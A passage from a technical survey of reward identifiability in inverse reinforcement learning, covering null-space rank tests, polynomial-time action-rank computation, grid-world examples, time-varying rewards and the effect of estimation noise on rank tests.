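Most policies that vary over time are not optimal for any time-homogeneous reward. By Proposition 7 of Shehab and colleagues, a policy is optimal for some time-homogeneous reward if and only if $\Xi$ is a linear combination of the columns of $\Gamma$ once we remove the rows for states that the agent cannot occupy at the time in question. This condition provides the existence test missing from the theorem of Cao and colleagues, which guarantees a unique reward "if it exists."

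The three-state example of Cao and colleagues shows what the condition requires. From A the agent chooses between B and C, while both actions at B lead to A and both actions at C lead to B. With four decisions there are 16 equations, and the matrix has rank 12, so the 16 entries of $\Xi$ must satisfy four linear conditions. Three of them are easy to guess. The two actions at B have the same consequences, so the agent must split its choices between them in the same way at times 1, 2 and 3. That makes two conditions, and the split at C at times 1 and 3 gives another. The remaining condition links the choices at A. If $\pi_t(B)$ and $\pi_t(C)$ are the probabilities of going from A to B and to C at time $t$, then

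$$\frac{\pi_0(B)}{\pi_0(C)}=\frac{\pi_3(B)}{\pi_2(C)}\qquad(\gamma=1,\ g=0).$$

An agent with $\lambda=1$ that earns 1 for each decision at B and nothing elsewhere satisfies this. It goes to B with probability 0.5 at its last decision, 0.731 at time 2 and 0.650 at time 0, and both ratios are 1.86. An agent that also went to B with probability 0.731 at time 0 would have a left-hand ratio of 2.72, so no choice of the six numbers gives a time-homogeneous reward that explains its behavior.

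When the condition fails, the observer learns that an assumption is wrong, but not which one. The reward may change over time, or the agent's discounting or terminal reward may differ from what the observer assumed. A policy estimated from data will also almost always fail the condition, because sampling noise pushes $\Xi$ out of the column space.

### From the null space to an answer

If a policy passes, the solutions of the system are one particular solution plus any vector in the null space of $\Gamma$. The observer cares only about the reward part of each solution, which is its first $mn$ coordinates. Let $K$ be the set of vectors formed by the first $mn$ coordinates of each vector in the null space. By Corollary 8, the rewards with the same optimal policy as $r$ are exactly the vectors $r+k$ with $k$ in $K$. By Corollary 15, the MDP is strongly identifiable if and only if $K$ contains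 only constant vectors.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the states that the agent can occupy at each time. Begin with the possible start states, and at each step add every state that some action can lead to with positive probability.
2. Build $\Gamma$ and delete the rows for all other combinations of time and state.
3. Compute a basis of the null space.
4. Keep the reward coordinates of each basis vector and find the dimension of the space they span. The MDP is strongly identifiable exactly when this dimension is one.

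None of these steps uses the policy.

In the A and B example, the null space has dimension 2. One basis vector is $(1,1,1,1,2,0,1,1)$, which raises every reward by 1, both soft values at time 1 by 1, and $V_0(A)$ by 2. The other changes only $V_0(B)$, which can take any value because the agent is never at B at time 0 and so no equation contains it. Projecting onto the reward coordinates sends the second vector to zero, so $K$ has dimension 1. Without the projection, an observer would count two dimensions and wrongly conclude that the reward is ambiguous.

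These unreached soft values are the only vectors that the projection removes. If a vector in the null space has zero reward coordinates, then the equations for the last decision make $V_{T-1}$ zero in every reachable state, the equations for the decision before do the same for $V_{T-2}$, and so on back to time 0. Let $N$ be the number of reachable combinations of time and state. The unreached values then account for exactly $Tn-N$ dimensions, and strong identifiability is equivalent to

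$$\operatorname{rank}\Gamma=mn+N-1$$

after the deletion. In the example this is $4+3-1=6$, which is the rank of the matrix above. If every state is reachable at every time, the required rank is $mn+Tn-1$, one less than the number of columns, like the $2n-1$ of Rolland and colleagues for two agents.

### Four and five decisions in the three-state example

In the example with states A, B and C, four decisions were too few and five were enough. The null-space test gives the same results. The agent can be in A at time 0, in B or C at time 1, in A or B at time 2, and in any of the three states from time 3 on.

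| | Four decisions | Five decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable combinations of time and state | 8 | 11 |
| Rows and columns after deletion | 16 × 18 | 22 × 21 |
| Rank | 12 | 16 |
| Dimension of the null space | 6 | 5 |
| Dimensions due to unreached soft values | 4 | 4 |
| Dimension of $K$ | 2 | 1 |

With four decisions, $K$ contains the change that adds 1 at A and subtracts 1 at B and C. The null space also gives the corresponding changes in the soft values. At time 3 they change by 1 at A and by −1 at B and C. At time 2 they don't change, at time 1 they change by −1 at B and C, and at time 0 the change at A is again zero. Both times the agent chooses between B and C before the final decision, the values of the two options have fallen by the same amount.

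The fifth decision helps because it lets the agent be at A with three decisions left, at time 2, which never happens with only four decisions in total. As explained earlier, the agent's choice at A between B and C shows how the rewards of B and C compare when two decisions are left, and how A's reward compares with theirs when three are left. With four left, the choice reveals nothing more. The next three decisions are then one at A and two at B on one route, and one at each state on the other, so the two routes have equal total rewards once B and C are known to have equal rewards.

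The deletion in step 2 matters as much as the projection. The full matrix for four decisions has 24 rows and rank 17, and its null space contains only constants and the soft values that go with them. An observer who forgot to delete rows would therefore conclude that the reward is identifiable. That conclusion applies to a different agent, one that can be in any state at any time and so would sometimes be at A with three decisions left.

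The test also resolves two examples that were difficult before. In the variant where the agent can go to A or B from either B or C, three decisions identify the reward even though full access does not hold. The reduced matrix has 10 rows, 15 columns, and rank 10, as the formula requires. Its rows are independent, so by Proposition 7 every policy with positive probabilities fits some reward, and that reward is unique up to a constant.

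In the random environment with states c, x and y, the rank over fixed action sequences was too low even though the reward was identifiable. For this environment, $\Gamma$ has 21 rows and 18 columns, and its rank is 15, again the required number. This test doesn't require deciding whether "actions" should include rules that depend on the state, because each row of $\Gamma$ belongs to one state at one time, so the equations at x and at y stay separate.

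### What the calculation costs

Shehab and colleagues describe the condition of Cao and colleagues as exponential in $T$, in contrast to their own polynomial-time test. For a five-by-five grid with four actions and 15 decisions, $\Gamma$ has 1,500 rows and 475 columns. Full action-rank, taken literally, requires a matrix with one row for each sequence of 14 actions, or $4^{14}$ (about 268 million) rows.

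Ordinary elimination on a 1,500 by 475 matrix takes at most about 340 million multiplications, which a laptop can do easily. Nearly all of the matrix's 712,500 entries are zero, because each equation involves only one reward, one current soft value and the soft values of at most five neighbouring cells. Doubling the horizon to 30 gives a 3,000 by 850 matrix and about six times as much work, while the list of action sequences would grow to $4^{29}$, nearly $3\times10^{17}$.

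An agent that starts in a corner of this grid needs eight moves to reach the opposite corner, so it can reach only 275 of the 375 combinations of time and state. The soft values at the other 100 appear in no equation, and each adds a dimension to the null space, which therefore has 101 dimensions even when the reward is strongly identifiable.

Shehab and colleagues mention that the cost falls further when every state is accessible at every time. One saving works in all cases, because the observer can eliminate the soft values before doing any linear algebra. Fix a reference action, say "up". For a change $k$ to the reward, let $D_t(s)$ be the expected discounted total of $k$ when the agent starts from $s$ at time $t$ and always goes up. Then $k$ is policy-preserving if and only if

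$$k(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[D_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a]=D_t(s)$$

for every other action $a$ and every reachable $s$ and $t$. Each equation compares two plans. In one, the agent takes action $a$ now and goes up from then on, and in the other it goes up throughout.

The original criterion required *all* policies to collect the same total of $k$, but there are far too many policies to compare. These equations reduce the test to $N(m-1)$ comparisons. If no single departure from the reference plan changes the total, then removing any policy's departures one at a time, starting with the last decision, turns it into the reference plan without changing its total.

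The matrix now has only $mn$ columns, and strong identifiability means its rank is $mn-1$. For the grid, the matrix has at most 1,125 rows and 100 columns, and elimination takes about 11 million multiplications. In the three-state example, four decisions give 8 rows and rank 4, because the comparison at A at time 0 repeats the one at time 2. Five decisions give 11 rows and rank 5.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a version of this for infinite state and action spaces, with the agent's own policy as the reference. They use the *advantage* of an action, which is how much more of $k$ the agent expects to collect by taking that action than by drawing one from its policy. A change preserves the distribution of the agent's trajectories if and only if the advantage of $k$ is zero at every decision, except in cases with probability zero.

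For rewards with finitely many parameters, they also connect this to curvature. The gradient of the agent's optimal value with respect to the rewards is its expected number of visits to each state-action pair, so the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) describes how the visits respond to a small change in the reward. With one parameter per state-action pair and $\gamma=1$, the null space of this Hessian is $K$. For an indifferent agent in the A and B example with $\lambda=1$, the Hessian works out as

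$$\tfrac14 vv^\top+\tfrac18 w_1w_1^\top+\tfrac18 w_2w_2^\top,$$

where $v=(1.5,-0.5,-0.5,-0.5)$ compares staying with moving at time 0, and $w_1=(1,-1,0,0)$ and $w_2=(0,0,1,-1)$ compare them at A and at B at time 1. Only constant vectors are orthogonal to all three. An agent with strong preferences has a different Hessian, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the null space is the same for every reward. This agrees with the fact that the null-space test doesn't depend on the policy.

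### Action-rank without the list

The contrast between polynomial and exponential running time slightly overstates the difficulty of testing full action-rank. Its definition involves exponentially many sequences, but the rank can be computed without listing them. The derivation below uses only the definition of the occupancy vector and is not from either paper.

Suppose the agent has followed some sequence of actions up to now. To continue, the observer needs to know two row vectors. One is the occupancy so far, $o$, and the other is the discounted distribution of the current state, $q$. Both start as the vector $e$ with a 1 for the start state. If the next action is $a$, they become

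$$q'=\gamma\,qP_a,\qquad o'=o+q'.$$

This update is linear in the pair $(o,q)$, which has $2n$ entries. If one pair is a linear combination of others, applying any action to all of them preserves that combination. The observer can therefore drop that pair without changing the span.

At each step, the observer keeps at most $2n$ independent pairs, updates each with all $m$ actions, and reduces the resulting pairs, at most $2nm$ of them, to a basis. After $T-1$ steps, the rank of the $o$ parts is the action-rank. For the grid, this means at most 200 pairs per step and 2,800 in total, instead of 268 million sequences.

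In the three-state example with $\gamma=1$, the pairs are visit counts together with a current state:

| Decisions counted | Visits to A, B, C and current state |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) at A |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) at B; (1, 0, 1) at C |
| 3 | (2, 1, 0) at A; (1, 1, 1) at B |
| 4 | (2, 2, 0) at B; (2, 1, 1) at C; (2, 1, 1) at A |
| 5 | (3, 2, 0) at A; (2, 2, 1) at B; (2, 1, 2) at C |

The visit counts have rank 2 after four decisions and rank 3 after five, as before. The fourth line shows why the record has to include the current state. Two of its entries have the same counts, but only the agent at A can go on to C. At the fifth decision, two routes reach B with counts (2, 2, 1), and the observer keeps one of them.

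The same problem arises in the theory of weighted automata. A weighted automaton reads a word and multiplies a vector by one matrix for each letter, much as an agent's state distribution changes with each action. Deciding whether two automata always give the same output requires the span of the vectors that all possible words produce. Kiefer (2020), in *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata*, describes how to compute a basis for this span with a number of operations proportional to the number of letters times the cube of the number of states. By his account, a polynomial-time method was implicit in a 1961 paper by Schützenberger, but textbooks from 1971 and 1974 still gave an exponential-time one, and Tzeng published an explicit polynomial-time algorithm in 1992. Kiefer's procedure collects words of every length, so it only has to extend new vectors. Action-rank concerns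 sequences of one fixed length, so the observer must update the whole basis at each step, which adds a factor of $T$.

The same method works for the state-dependent reading of action-rank, which is necessary for random environments. A rule assigns an action to each state, so there are $m^n$ rules, or about $10^{15}$ for the grid. Each row of a rule's transition matrix comes from the action chosen in that state, so changing the action in one state changes one row. Given a base rule, $n(m-1)$ rules differ from it in a single state. Any other rule's matrix equals the base matrix plus the single-row differences for the states where the two rules differ. Its effect on any pair is therefore a linear combination of the effects of the base rule and the $n(m-1)$ single-state changes, so the observer has to try only these $n(m-1)+1$ rules at each step, or 76 for the grid.

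For the environment with states c, x and y, 7 rules replace 27. The base rule is "a everywhere", and following it twice gives the occupancy vector $(1,1,1)$. Changing the action at y to b for the second decision gives $(1,1.5,0.5)$. Changing the action at c to d for both decisions gives $(3,0,0)$. The rank is 3, as in the longer calculation.

Both tests run in polynomial time, and with full access they give the same answer, provided that the action-rank is over rules. The null-space test also works without full access, and it produces a basis of $K$, which shows where in the environment the ambiguity lies.

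### Three grids

Shehab and colleagues applied the test to three versions of the five-by-five grid, with 15 decisions, a single start state and no assumptions about the form of the reward. As before, each move fails with probability 0.1.

| Grid | Start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open | any cell | $K$ contains only constants, so the reward is strongly identifiable |
| A strip of cells that the agent can leave but not enter from outside | inside the strip | $K$ has more than one dimension, along the cells of the strip |
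| A wall beside the left column, where the agent can only move up | bottom left corner | $K$ has more than one dimension, along the cells beside the wall |

The last two decisions are enough to explain the result for the open grid. With 15 decisions in total, the agent can be in any cell at either of these two. As shown earlier for such an agent, a policy-preserving change can depend only on the cell, and its expected value in the next cell must not depend on the action. All the neighbours of a cell must therefore have the same change. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, the change is then constant across the black cells and across the white cells. If pushing against the outer wall usually leaves the agent where it is, the same comparison shows that an edge cell must have the same change as its neighbours, which are the other colour, so the change must be constant over the whole grid.

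In the grid with the wall, all four actions in a walled cell have the same effect, so the agent can't choose its route until the wall ends. If it never comes back, every run includes exactly one decision in each walled cell. Adding the same bonus to all four actions in such a cell then doesn't change the policy, as at the maze entrance whose door closes behind the mouse, so each walled cell adds a dimension to $K$. Shehab and colleagues conclude that the reward in these cells can change arbitrarily without affecting the policy. That is slightly too strong for cells the agent passes through, because the observer can still see which of the four actions it prefers there.

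The strip is a less clear case, because being unable to return does not by itself hide the reward. In the example of the two rooms with a one-way door, the agent could stay in room 1 for as long as it wanted, and its choice of when to leave revealed how much it liked the room. The agent in the strip presumably had too little control over how long it stayed in each cell.

The chessboard pattern also explains why the reward was no longer strongly identifiable when Shehab and colleagues removed self-transitions from the open grid. Without them, every move changes the colour of the agent's square, so the agent's behaviour cannot reveal a bonus for one colour.

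This bonus is one of many undetectable changes. After its fifteenth decision, an agent that starts in a corner is always on a square of the colour opposite to the corner's. Suppose a potential $\Phi$ is zero on all squares of that opposite colour. Shaping with $\Phi$ changes the total of every run by $\Phi(s_0)-\gamma^{15}\Phi(s_{15})$, and the last term is always zero, so the change depends only on the starting square. $\Phi$ can take any value on each of the grid's 13 squares of the corner's colour, as it could on every square if the horizon were infinite. Together with the constants, this gives at least 14 dimensions of undetectable changes.

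A chance of staying put repairs this only if the agent's actions affect the colour it ends up on. Suppose the grid is four by four with opposite edges joined, so that every cell has four neighbours, and the agent slips as before. Whatever its cell and action, the agent then stays put with probability 0.02 and changes colour with probability 0.98. The colour is an exogenous variable, like the temperature in the mouse's maze, so a bonus for black squares stays hidden. The null-space test therefore fails at every horizon, even though the graph has self-loops and is aperiodic. The grid that Shehab and colleagues used avoids this problem because an agent at its outer edge has a different chance of staying put from one in the middle.

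## Weaker goals and prior knowledge when the test fails (2024 to 2026)

When an environment fails the null-space test, the policy still determines the reward up to the changes in $K$. This is enough to answer any question that those changes don't affect. For other questions, the observer has to add knowledge about the reward or choose between the rewards that fit the policy.

### Totals instead of single rewards

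In the earlier example, both doors in room A lead to room B, and both doors in B lead to A. With two decisions and $\gamma=1$, an observer cannot detect a change to the reward that adds 1 in A and subtracts 1 in B. But this change doesn't alter the total reward of any run, so an observer who only wants to compare whole runs can ignore it.

Shehab and colleagues call an MDP *almost-strongly identifiable* if the total rewards of any two reward functions with the same optimal policy differ by the same constant on every trajectory. Weak identifiability lets the constant depend on the start state. Strong identifiability implies almost-strong identifiability, which implies weak identifiability. Almost-strong and weak identifiability are equivalent when there is only one start state.

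An example with three decisions shows the difference between them. A run that starts in A has two decisions in A and one in B, while a run that starts in B has one in A and two in B. A bonus of 1 for each decision in A adds 2 to every run from A and 1 to every run from B, so the policy stays the same. The observer can compare two runs from the same room, but cannot tell which room the agent would rather start in.

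| Environment ($\gamma=1$) | Weak | Almost-strong | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and move, start in A, two decisions | yes | yes | yes |
| Two doors per room, start in either, two decisions | yes | yes | no |
| Two doors per room, start in either, three decisions | yes | no | no |
| Every action leads to A or B at random, start in A, two decisions | no | no | no |

To test for these properties, let $M_{s_0}$ be the path matrix for start state $s_0$. As before, a change has equal totals on all trajectories from $s_0$ exactly when it is a constant vector plus a vector in the null space of $M_{s_0}$. The MDP is therefore weakly identifiable if and only if

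$$K\subseteq\bigcap_{s_0}\big(\operatorname{span}(\mathbf 1)+\ker M_{s_0}\big).$$

The condition for almost-strong identifiability is $K\subseteq\operatorname{span}(\mathbf 1)+\ker M$, where $M$ stacks the matrices for all start states. Both conditions also apply when transitions are random.

The matrix can have too many rows to store. In the open five-by-five grid, an agent away from the edges has four actions, and each can lead to five cells, so a run of 15 decisions can go up to $20^{15}$ ways, more than $10^{19}$. Shehab and colleagues avoid storing the matrix by computing a basis of $K$ and then adding up each basis vector's entries along one trajectory at a time. The MDP is almost-strongly identifiable exactly when each basis vector has the same total on every trajectory. This method needs little memory and can stop as soon as two totals for the same basis vector differ. If none differ,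 it has to go through every trajectory.

Backward induction, which the paper doesn't use for this purpose, gives the answer in polynomial time. All the totals are equal exactly when the largest equals the smallest. For a basis vector $k$, the largest total obtainable from state $s$ at time $t$ is

$$U_t(s)=\max_a\Big[k(s,a)+\gamma\max_{s'}U_{t+1}(s')\Big],\qquad U_T=0,$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states that action $a$ can lead to. Replacing both maxima with minima gives the smallest total, $L_t(s)$. The MDP is weakly identifiable if $U_0=L_0$ at every start state for every basis vector. It is almost-strongly identifiable if, in addition, each basis vector has the same value of $U_0$ at all start states. For the grid, this takes about 15,000 additions per basis vector.

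For the bonus in room A with three decisions, both recursions give 2 from A and 1 from B, so the MDP is weakly but not almost-strongly identifiable. For the earlier bonus of 10 in an environment with random moves, they give 10 and 0, so the MDP is not even weakly identifiable.

### Known features

Known features help with a fixed number of decisions too, as they did with several agents and with budgets. Write the reward as $r=F\omega$, where each column of $F$ is a feature and $\omega$ holds the unknown weights. Two such rewards differ by a combination of features, so the only changes left to worry about are those in

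$$K\cap\operatorname{ran}(F),$$

where $\operatorname{ran}(F)$ is the span of the features. The reward is strongly identifiable if this intersection contains only constant vectors. If the features cannot express a non-zero constant, the intersection is then just zero, and the observer recovers the reward exactly.

With two doors per room and two decisions, $K$ contains every change that adds the same amount to both doors of a room. If the agent only cares about avoiding the second door in each room, the feature is $(0,1,0,1)$, which is not in $K$, so the observer can recover its weight. If the agent only cares about being in B, the feature is $(0,0,1,1)$, which is in $K$, so the observer learns nothing about its weight.

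Shehab and colleagues tested features on the grid with a wall beside the left column, which had failed the test for unrestricted rewards. In their example, an observer wants to learn how much an agent values two landmarks, a burger joint and a charging station. Each feature is the negative of the Manhattan distance (the number of horizontal and vertical steps) to one landmark. The agent started in the bottom left corner and made 15 decisions. The reward was strongly identifiable for all four landmark placements they present. The observer could recover it exactly in three of them and up to a constant in the fourth.

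Let $d_1(s)$ and $d_2(s)$ be the distances from cell $s$ to the two landmarks. The sum $w_1d_1(s)+w_2d_2(s)$ can be the same non-zero number in every cell only if the landmarks are in opposite corners. Comparing the sum at the two landmarks gives $w_1=w_2$, so $d_1+d_2$ must be the same everywhere. Every cell then lies on a shortest path between the landmarks, which is possible only in the opposite-corner layout. There the distances always add up to 8, and an agent that likes both landmarks equally behaves just like one that likes neither, because each step towards one landmark is a step away from the other. The reward is still identifiable up to a constant, but the observer learns only the difference between the two weights, not the weights themselves.

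It is unsurprising that all four placements succeed, because the features span only two dimensions of the 100-dimensional reward space and would need a special form to overlap with the ambiguity, which in this grid lies along the cells beside the wall. Most of the information comes from assuming that the reward depends only on the two distances. This assumption can be tested against the data, because two weights and the soft values will rarely satisfy all the equations if the reward depends on anything else.

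The reward is also exactly identified if the observer knows some policy whose expected immediate reward is zero in every state, a result that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* credits to van der Laan and colleagues (2026). The same idea works with a fixed number of decisions. Let $k$ be a policy-preserving change to the reward whose expected value under this policy is zero in every state. Following the policy from any reachable state then collects a total of zero. Every other way of acting from that state must collect the same total, including taking action $a$ once and then following the policy, which collects $k(s,a)$. Hence $k(s,a)=0$ for every pair the agent can reach. This condition generalises the economists' reference action with known payoffs and likewise requires one known number per state.

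### Rewards that change over time

The mouse in the maze may search for food, then become thirsty and look for water. If its reward can change at every step, any choice of soft values again gives a reward that fits its behavior, so the ambiguity is far larger than with a fixed reward.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay reduce this ambiguity by looking for the reward that changes as few times as possible. Maximising the number of zeros in a vector under linear constraints is hard in general, but they found an exact polynomial-time algorithm for this case:

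1. Start at the last decision and find the longest final stretch of decisions that one constant-in-time reward can explain. Each check asks whether a linear system has a solution.
2. Choose a reward and soft values that solve the system for this stretch.
3. Treat the soft values at the beginning of the stretch as the terminal reward for the decisions before it, and repeat.

Bisection speeds up the first step. If one reward explains a stretch, it also explains any shorter stretch with the same end, so the observer can halve the range of possible starting points with each check. In the experiments, with 25 states, 5 actions, 50 decisions and 5 switches, finding a switch takes about six checks, each with at most 1,375 unknowns. Trying every placement of the five switches would require testing 1.9 million combinations.

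The choice of soft values in step 2 cannot shorten the next stretch, because shaping can adapt a reward to any choice. If a constant reward $r$ explains a stretch that ends with soft values $\nu$, and the algorithm requires soft values $V$ there instead, set $\Phi=V-\nu$. The reward $r+\Phi-\gamma\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$ is also constant over the stretch and explains the same choices. (The published proof adjusts the reward only at the last step, which would make it vary within the stretch, but shaping it at every step fixes the argument.) Each of the algorithm's stretches therefore reaches back as far as possible. Counting back from the end, the $k$th switch in any other explanation comes no earlier than the algorithm's $k$th switch, so no explanation has fewer switches.

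But the smallest number of switches does not always determine when they happened. Suppose an agent in the two rooms with stay and move makes four decisions and may start in either room, with $\lambda=\gamma=1$ and $g=0$. It earns 1 for each decision in B at times 0 and 1, then 1 for each decision in A at times 2 and 3. Backward induction gives log-odds of 1, −1, −1 and 0 for choosing B as the next room at times 0 to 3. A constant reward of 1 for decisions in A explains the last three of these, so the algorithm puts the switch between times 0 and 1, one step too early, and explains the first choice by a reward of 2 for choosing B. Both accounts have one switch, and the observer can't tell them apart because the value of being in B at time 1 affects only the choice made at time 0.

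The experiments avoided such ties by using random rewards that depended on the action. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay placed five switches at random and changed each reward at each switch by a random amount, with an upper limit that varied from 0.1 to 0.4. They measured the match between the true and inferred stretches with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 on average for random guessing. These are averages over ten reward functions:

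| Observed trajectories | Adjusted Rand index | Switches found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.968 | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.726 | 3.5 |
| 400,000 | 0.566 | 2.0 |
| 200,000 | 0.393 | 1.1 |

With sampled data, the algorithm lets each log-probability vary within an interval around its estimate, because noise would otherwise rule out a constant reward almost everywhere. If visits are spread evenly over the cells, 200,000 trajectories give 8,000 visits per cell and time step. For an action with probability 0.2, the paper's formula then allows an error of about 0.14 in the log-probability, which is enough to hide many smaller changes. With 8 million trajectories, the allowed error falls to about 0.02. The algorithm therefore misses real switches when data are scarce, but it doesn't report false ones.

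### A few unknown features

Rewards may also change gradually, as when thirst builds up. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay assume that the reward at each time is then a weighted sum of the same few features, with weights that change. The observer knows neither the features nor the weights. A matrix whose columns are the rewards at each time has rank at most the number of features, so the observer can look for the lowest-rank matrix that fits the policy.

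Minimising the rank is hard too, and here there is no easier way to get the exact answer. The paper instead minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. This problem is convex, so a solver can find its optimum, but the solution need not have the lowest possible rank.

In the test, an agent on a five-by-five grid valued a home cell and a water cell, with weights that followed a random walk. The method recovered features close to the true ones, but the comparison is partly visual. Many sets of features span the same space, so the recovered features first had to be aligned with the true ones, which an observer could not do without knowing the true features.

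The transfer test is more informative. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay learned rewards from the exact policy in an open grid, then used them to predict behaviour in a grid with barriers and in one with sticky cells, where every action leaves the agent in place with probability 0.8. They scored the predictions by the log-likelihood of the true agent's runs, so values closer to zero are better.

| Source of the prediction | Barriers | Sticky cells |
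|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Reward with the smallest nuclear norm | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |
| Dynamic IRL, with random-walk weights | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, with a constant reward | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |

The nuclear-norm reward closed 94% of the performance gap between using the old policy and using the true reward in the grid with barriers, and 73% in the sticky grid. A reward that explains the old behaviour can do worse in a new environment than the unchanged old policy. Maximum-entropy IRL did so in both grids, even though it had the true features, and dynamic IRL did so in one.

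Both methods of Shehab, Tercan and Ozay make the reward depend on time, so it changes at the same moment in every run. A mouse, however, probably becomes thirsty at different times in different runs. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) use a small recurrent network to estimate the agent's current goal from its past behaviour, then fit a separate reward to each goal. Their model predicted held-out behaviour better than the alternatives they tried. This supports the idea that agents switch between goals, but it can't determine which reward belongs to each goal, because rewards that lead to the same policy predict held-out behaviour equally well.

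### Choosing among the rewards that fit

If no further assumption is justified, the observer has to act on a set of rewards, and choosing any one of them is risky. Villin and colleagues learned rewards from 100 demonstrations in a single random environment with 20 states, then planned with them in 1,000 new environments. The worst-case loss was 0.18 or 0.24, depending on how they had generated the set of environments that the single one came from. Copying the demonstrated behaviour gave lower losses, 0.15 and 0.20.

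Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the whole set of compatible rewards and choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case error for the intended use. In their example, Alice drives on a three-lane road and values the balls, squares and triangles on it at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The observer has one demonstration and five comparisons, and wants to know how much better always steering right is for Alice than always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. The compatible rewards give answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so the method returns the midpoint, 0.2, and reports that the error could be as large as 0.82. Using an arbitrary compatible reward could double that error. The range is more useful here than the midpoint, because it includes both negative and positive values, which shows that the observer doesn't yet know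 which policy Alice prefers.

For an entropy-regularised agent, the compatible rewards form the unbounded set $r+K$. The difference in value between two policies is linear in the reward, so without limits on the rewards, the observer either knows it exactly or can't bound it at all. If the agent in the rooms with two doors chooses evenly, and the observer knows that every reward is between 0 and 1, a decision in B may be worth up to 1 more or 1 less than a decision in A. If someone then replaces one door in each room with the option of staying, and the rewards still depend only on the room, an agent in A with two decisions and $\lambda=1$ will leave on its first decision with a probability between 0.27 and 0.73. A prediction of 0.5 is wrong by at most 0.23, while a prediction based on an arbitrary compatible reward can be wrong by 0.46.

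The best reward to plan with may lie outside the compatible set. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with three actions and two compatible rewards, $(1,0,0.5)$ and $(0,1,0.5)$. Planning with either one can lose 1 if the other is true. Planning with a reward that favours the third action loses at most 0.5, although neither compatible reward makes that action best.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, show that, without further assumptions, no method can efficiently learn the whole set of rewards that fit the demonstrated behaviour when the state space is large, even if the rewards and transitions are linear in known features. They instead score each reward by how much value the demonstrated behaviour loses under it compared with the best behaviour, rather than classifying the reward as fitting or not. In the linear case, the data needed to estimate this score depend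 on the number of features, not the number of states. The score applies to agents without the entropy term. A reward of zero everywhere always fits such agents perfectly, so a good score alone doesn't make a reward informative.

Another option is to average the compatible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, note that a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others. They propose a prior that treats policies equally, and derive the average compatible reward for an infinite horizon. For an entropy-regularised agent, the compatible rewards are $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a]$ for any function $v$. If each $v(s)$ is equally likely to be anywhere between $-C$ and $C$, the terms in $v$ average to zero, so the average reward is $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid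 s)$.

This average can be computed without knowing the transition probabilities, but it contains no information about how the agent would adapt. An entropy-regularised agent with this reward has a soft value of zero in every state, so it follows the old policy $\pi$ in every environment. Lazzati and Metelli found a similar tendency in simulations where they planned in the new environment without the entropy term. On a ten-by-ten grid with the directions of movement reversed, the resulting policies mostly repeated the expert's old actions.

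## Applying rank tests to estimated policies and dynamics (2021 to 2026)

The tests so far assume that the transition probabilities and the policy are known exactly. In practice an observer has to estimate both, usually by counting. Cao and colleagues give the simplest estimators. They estimate the probability of an action in a state as the fraction of visits to that state in which the agent took the action, and the probability of a transition as the fraction of those times that the agent then moved to the given next state. With enough data these estimates approach the true values, but the rank of a matrix built from them may not approach the true rank.

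### Noise can hide a null space

Suppose there are two rooms and two actions, $a$ and $b$, and both actions lead to each room with probability one half. As shown earlier, for an agent that may start in either room and makes two decisions, the reward is strongly identifiable exactly when $P_a-P_b$ has rank 1. Here $P_a-P_b$ is zero, so the reward is not strongly identifiable.

An observer who has recorded 1,000 uses of each action in each room might instead find

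$$\hat P_a-\hat P_b=\begin{pmatrix}0.03&-0.03\\-0.01&0.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has rank 1, so the environment passes the test. An observer who then computes how much better one room is than the other divides the sampling error in the policy by the sampling error in the transitions. A million records would shrink the entries to about 0.0007, but the rank would still be 1 unless the counts matched exactly.

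Prior knowledge can prevent this mistake. In the mouse's maze, an estimated transition matrix will nearly always make the temperature appear to depend slightly on what the mouse does. An observer who knows that the mouse can't affect the temperature can build this into the estimate, and the test will then fail, as it should.

The opposite mistake, estimating a matrix with too low a rank, can happen when a transition is rare. If an action has a 1% chance of leaving the agent where it is, an observer who sees 50 uses of it has a 60% chance of never seeing the agent stay.

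### Singular values

A matrix maps the vectors of length 1 to an ellipsoid, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes, including any that are zero. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values. If the matrix has at least as many rows as columns, its smallest singular value is the smallest factor by which it stretches any non-zero vector, so a very small value means that some change to the unknowns hardly affects the data.

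Cao and colleagues remark that the stability of the recovered reward depends mainly on the ratio of the largest singular value to the second-smallest. They use the second-smallest because constants always make the smallest one zero in their two-agent equations. They expect the same to hold for their finite-horizon results.

In the earlier example of two rooms with stay and move, the two agents had discount factors 0.5 and 0.8, and the rank test required only that these differ. If the discount factors are 0.5 and 0.51, the rank is still 3, but the second-smallest singular value falls from 0.25 to 0.0089 and the ratio rises from about 9.5 to about 250. The two agents then behave so similarly that small errors in their estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

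### How accurate the transitions must be

In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland and colleagues give a version of their test for estimated transitions. Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper bound on the error in each transition matrix, measured by the largest singular value of the difference between the estimated and the true matrix. Let $\hat\sigma$ be the second-smallest singular value of the stacked two-agent matrix built from the estimates. By their Theorem 8, the true matrix has the required rank $2n-1$ if

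$$\hat\sigma>\varepsilon\sqrt{2m}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2).$$

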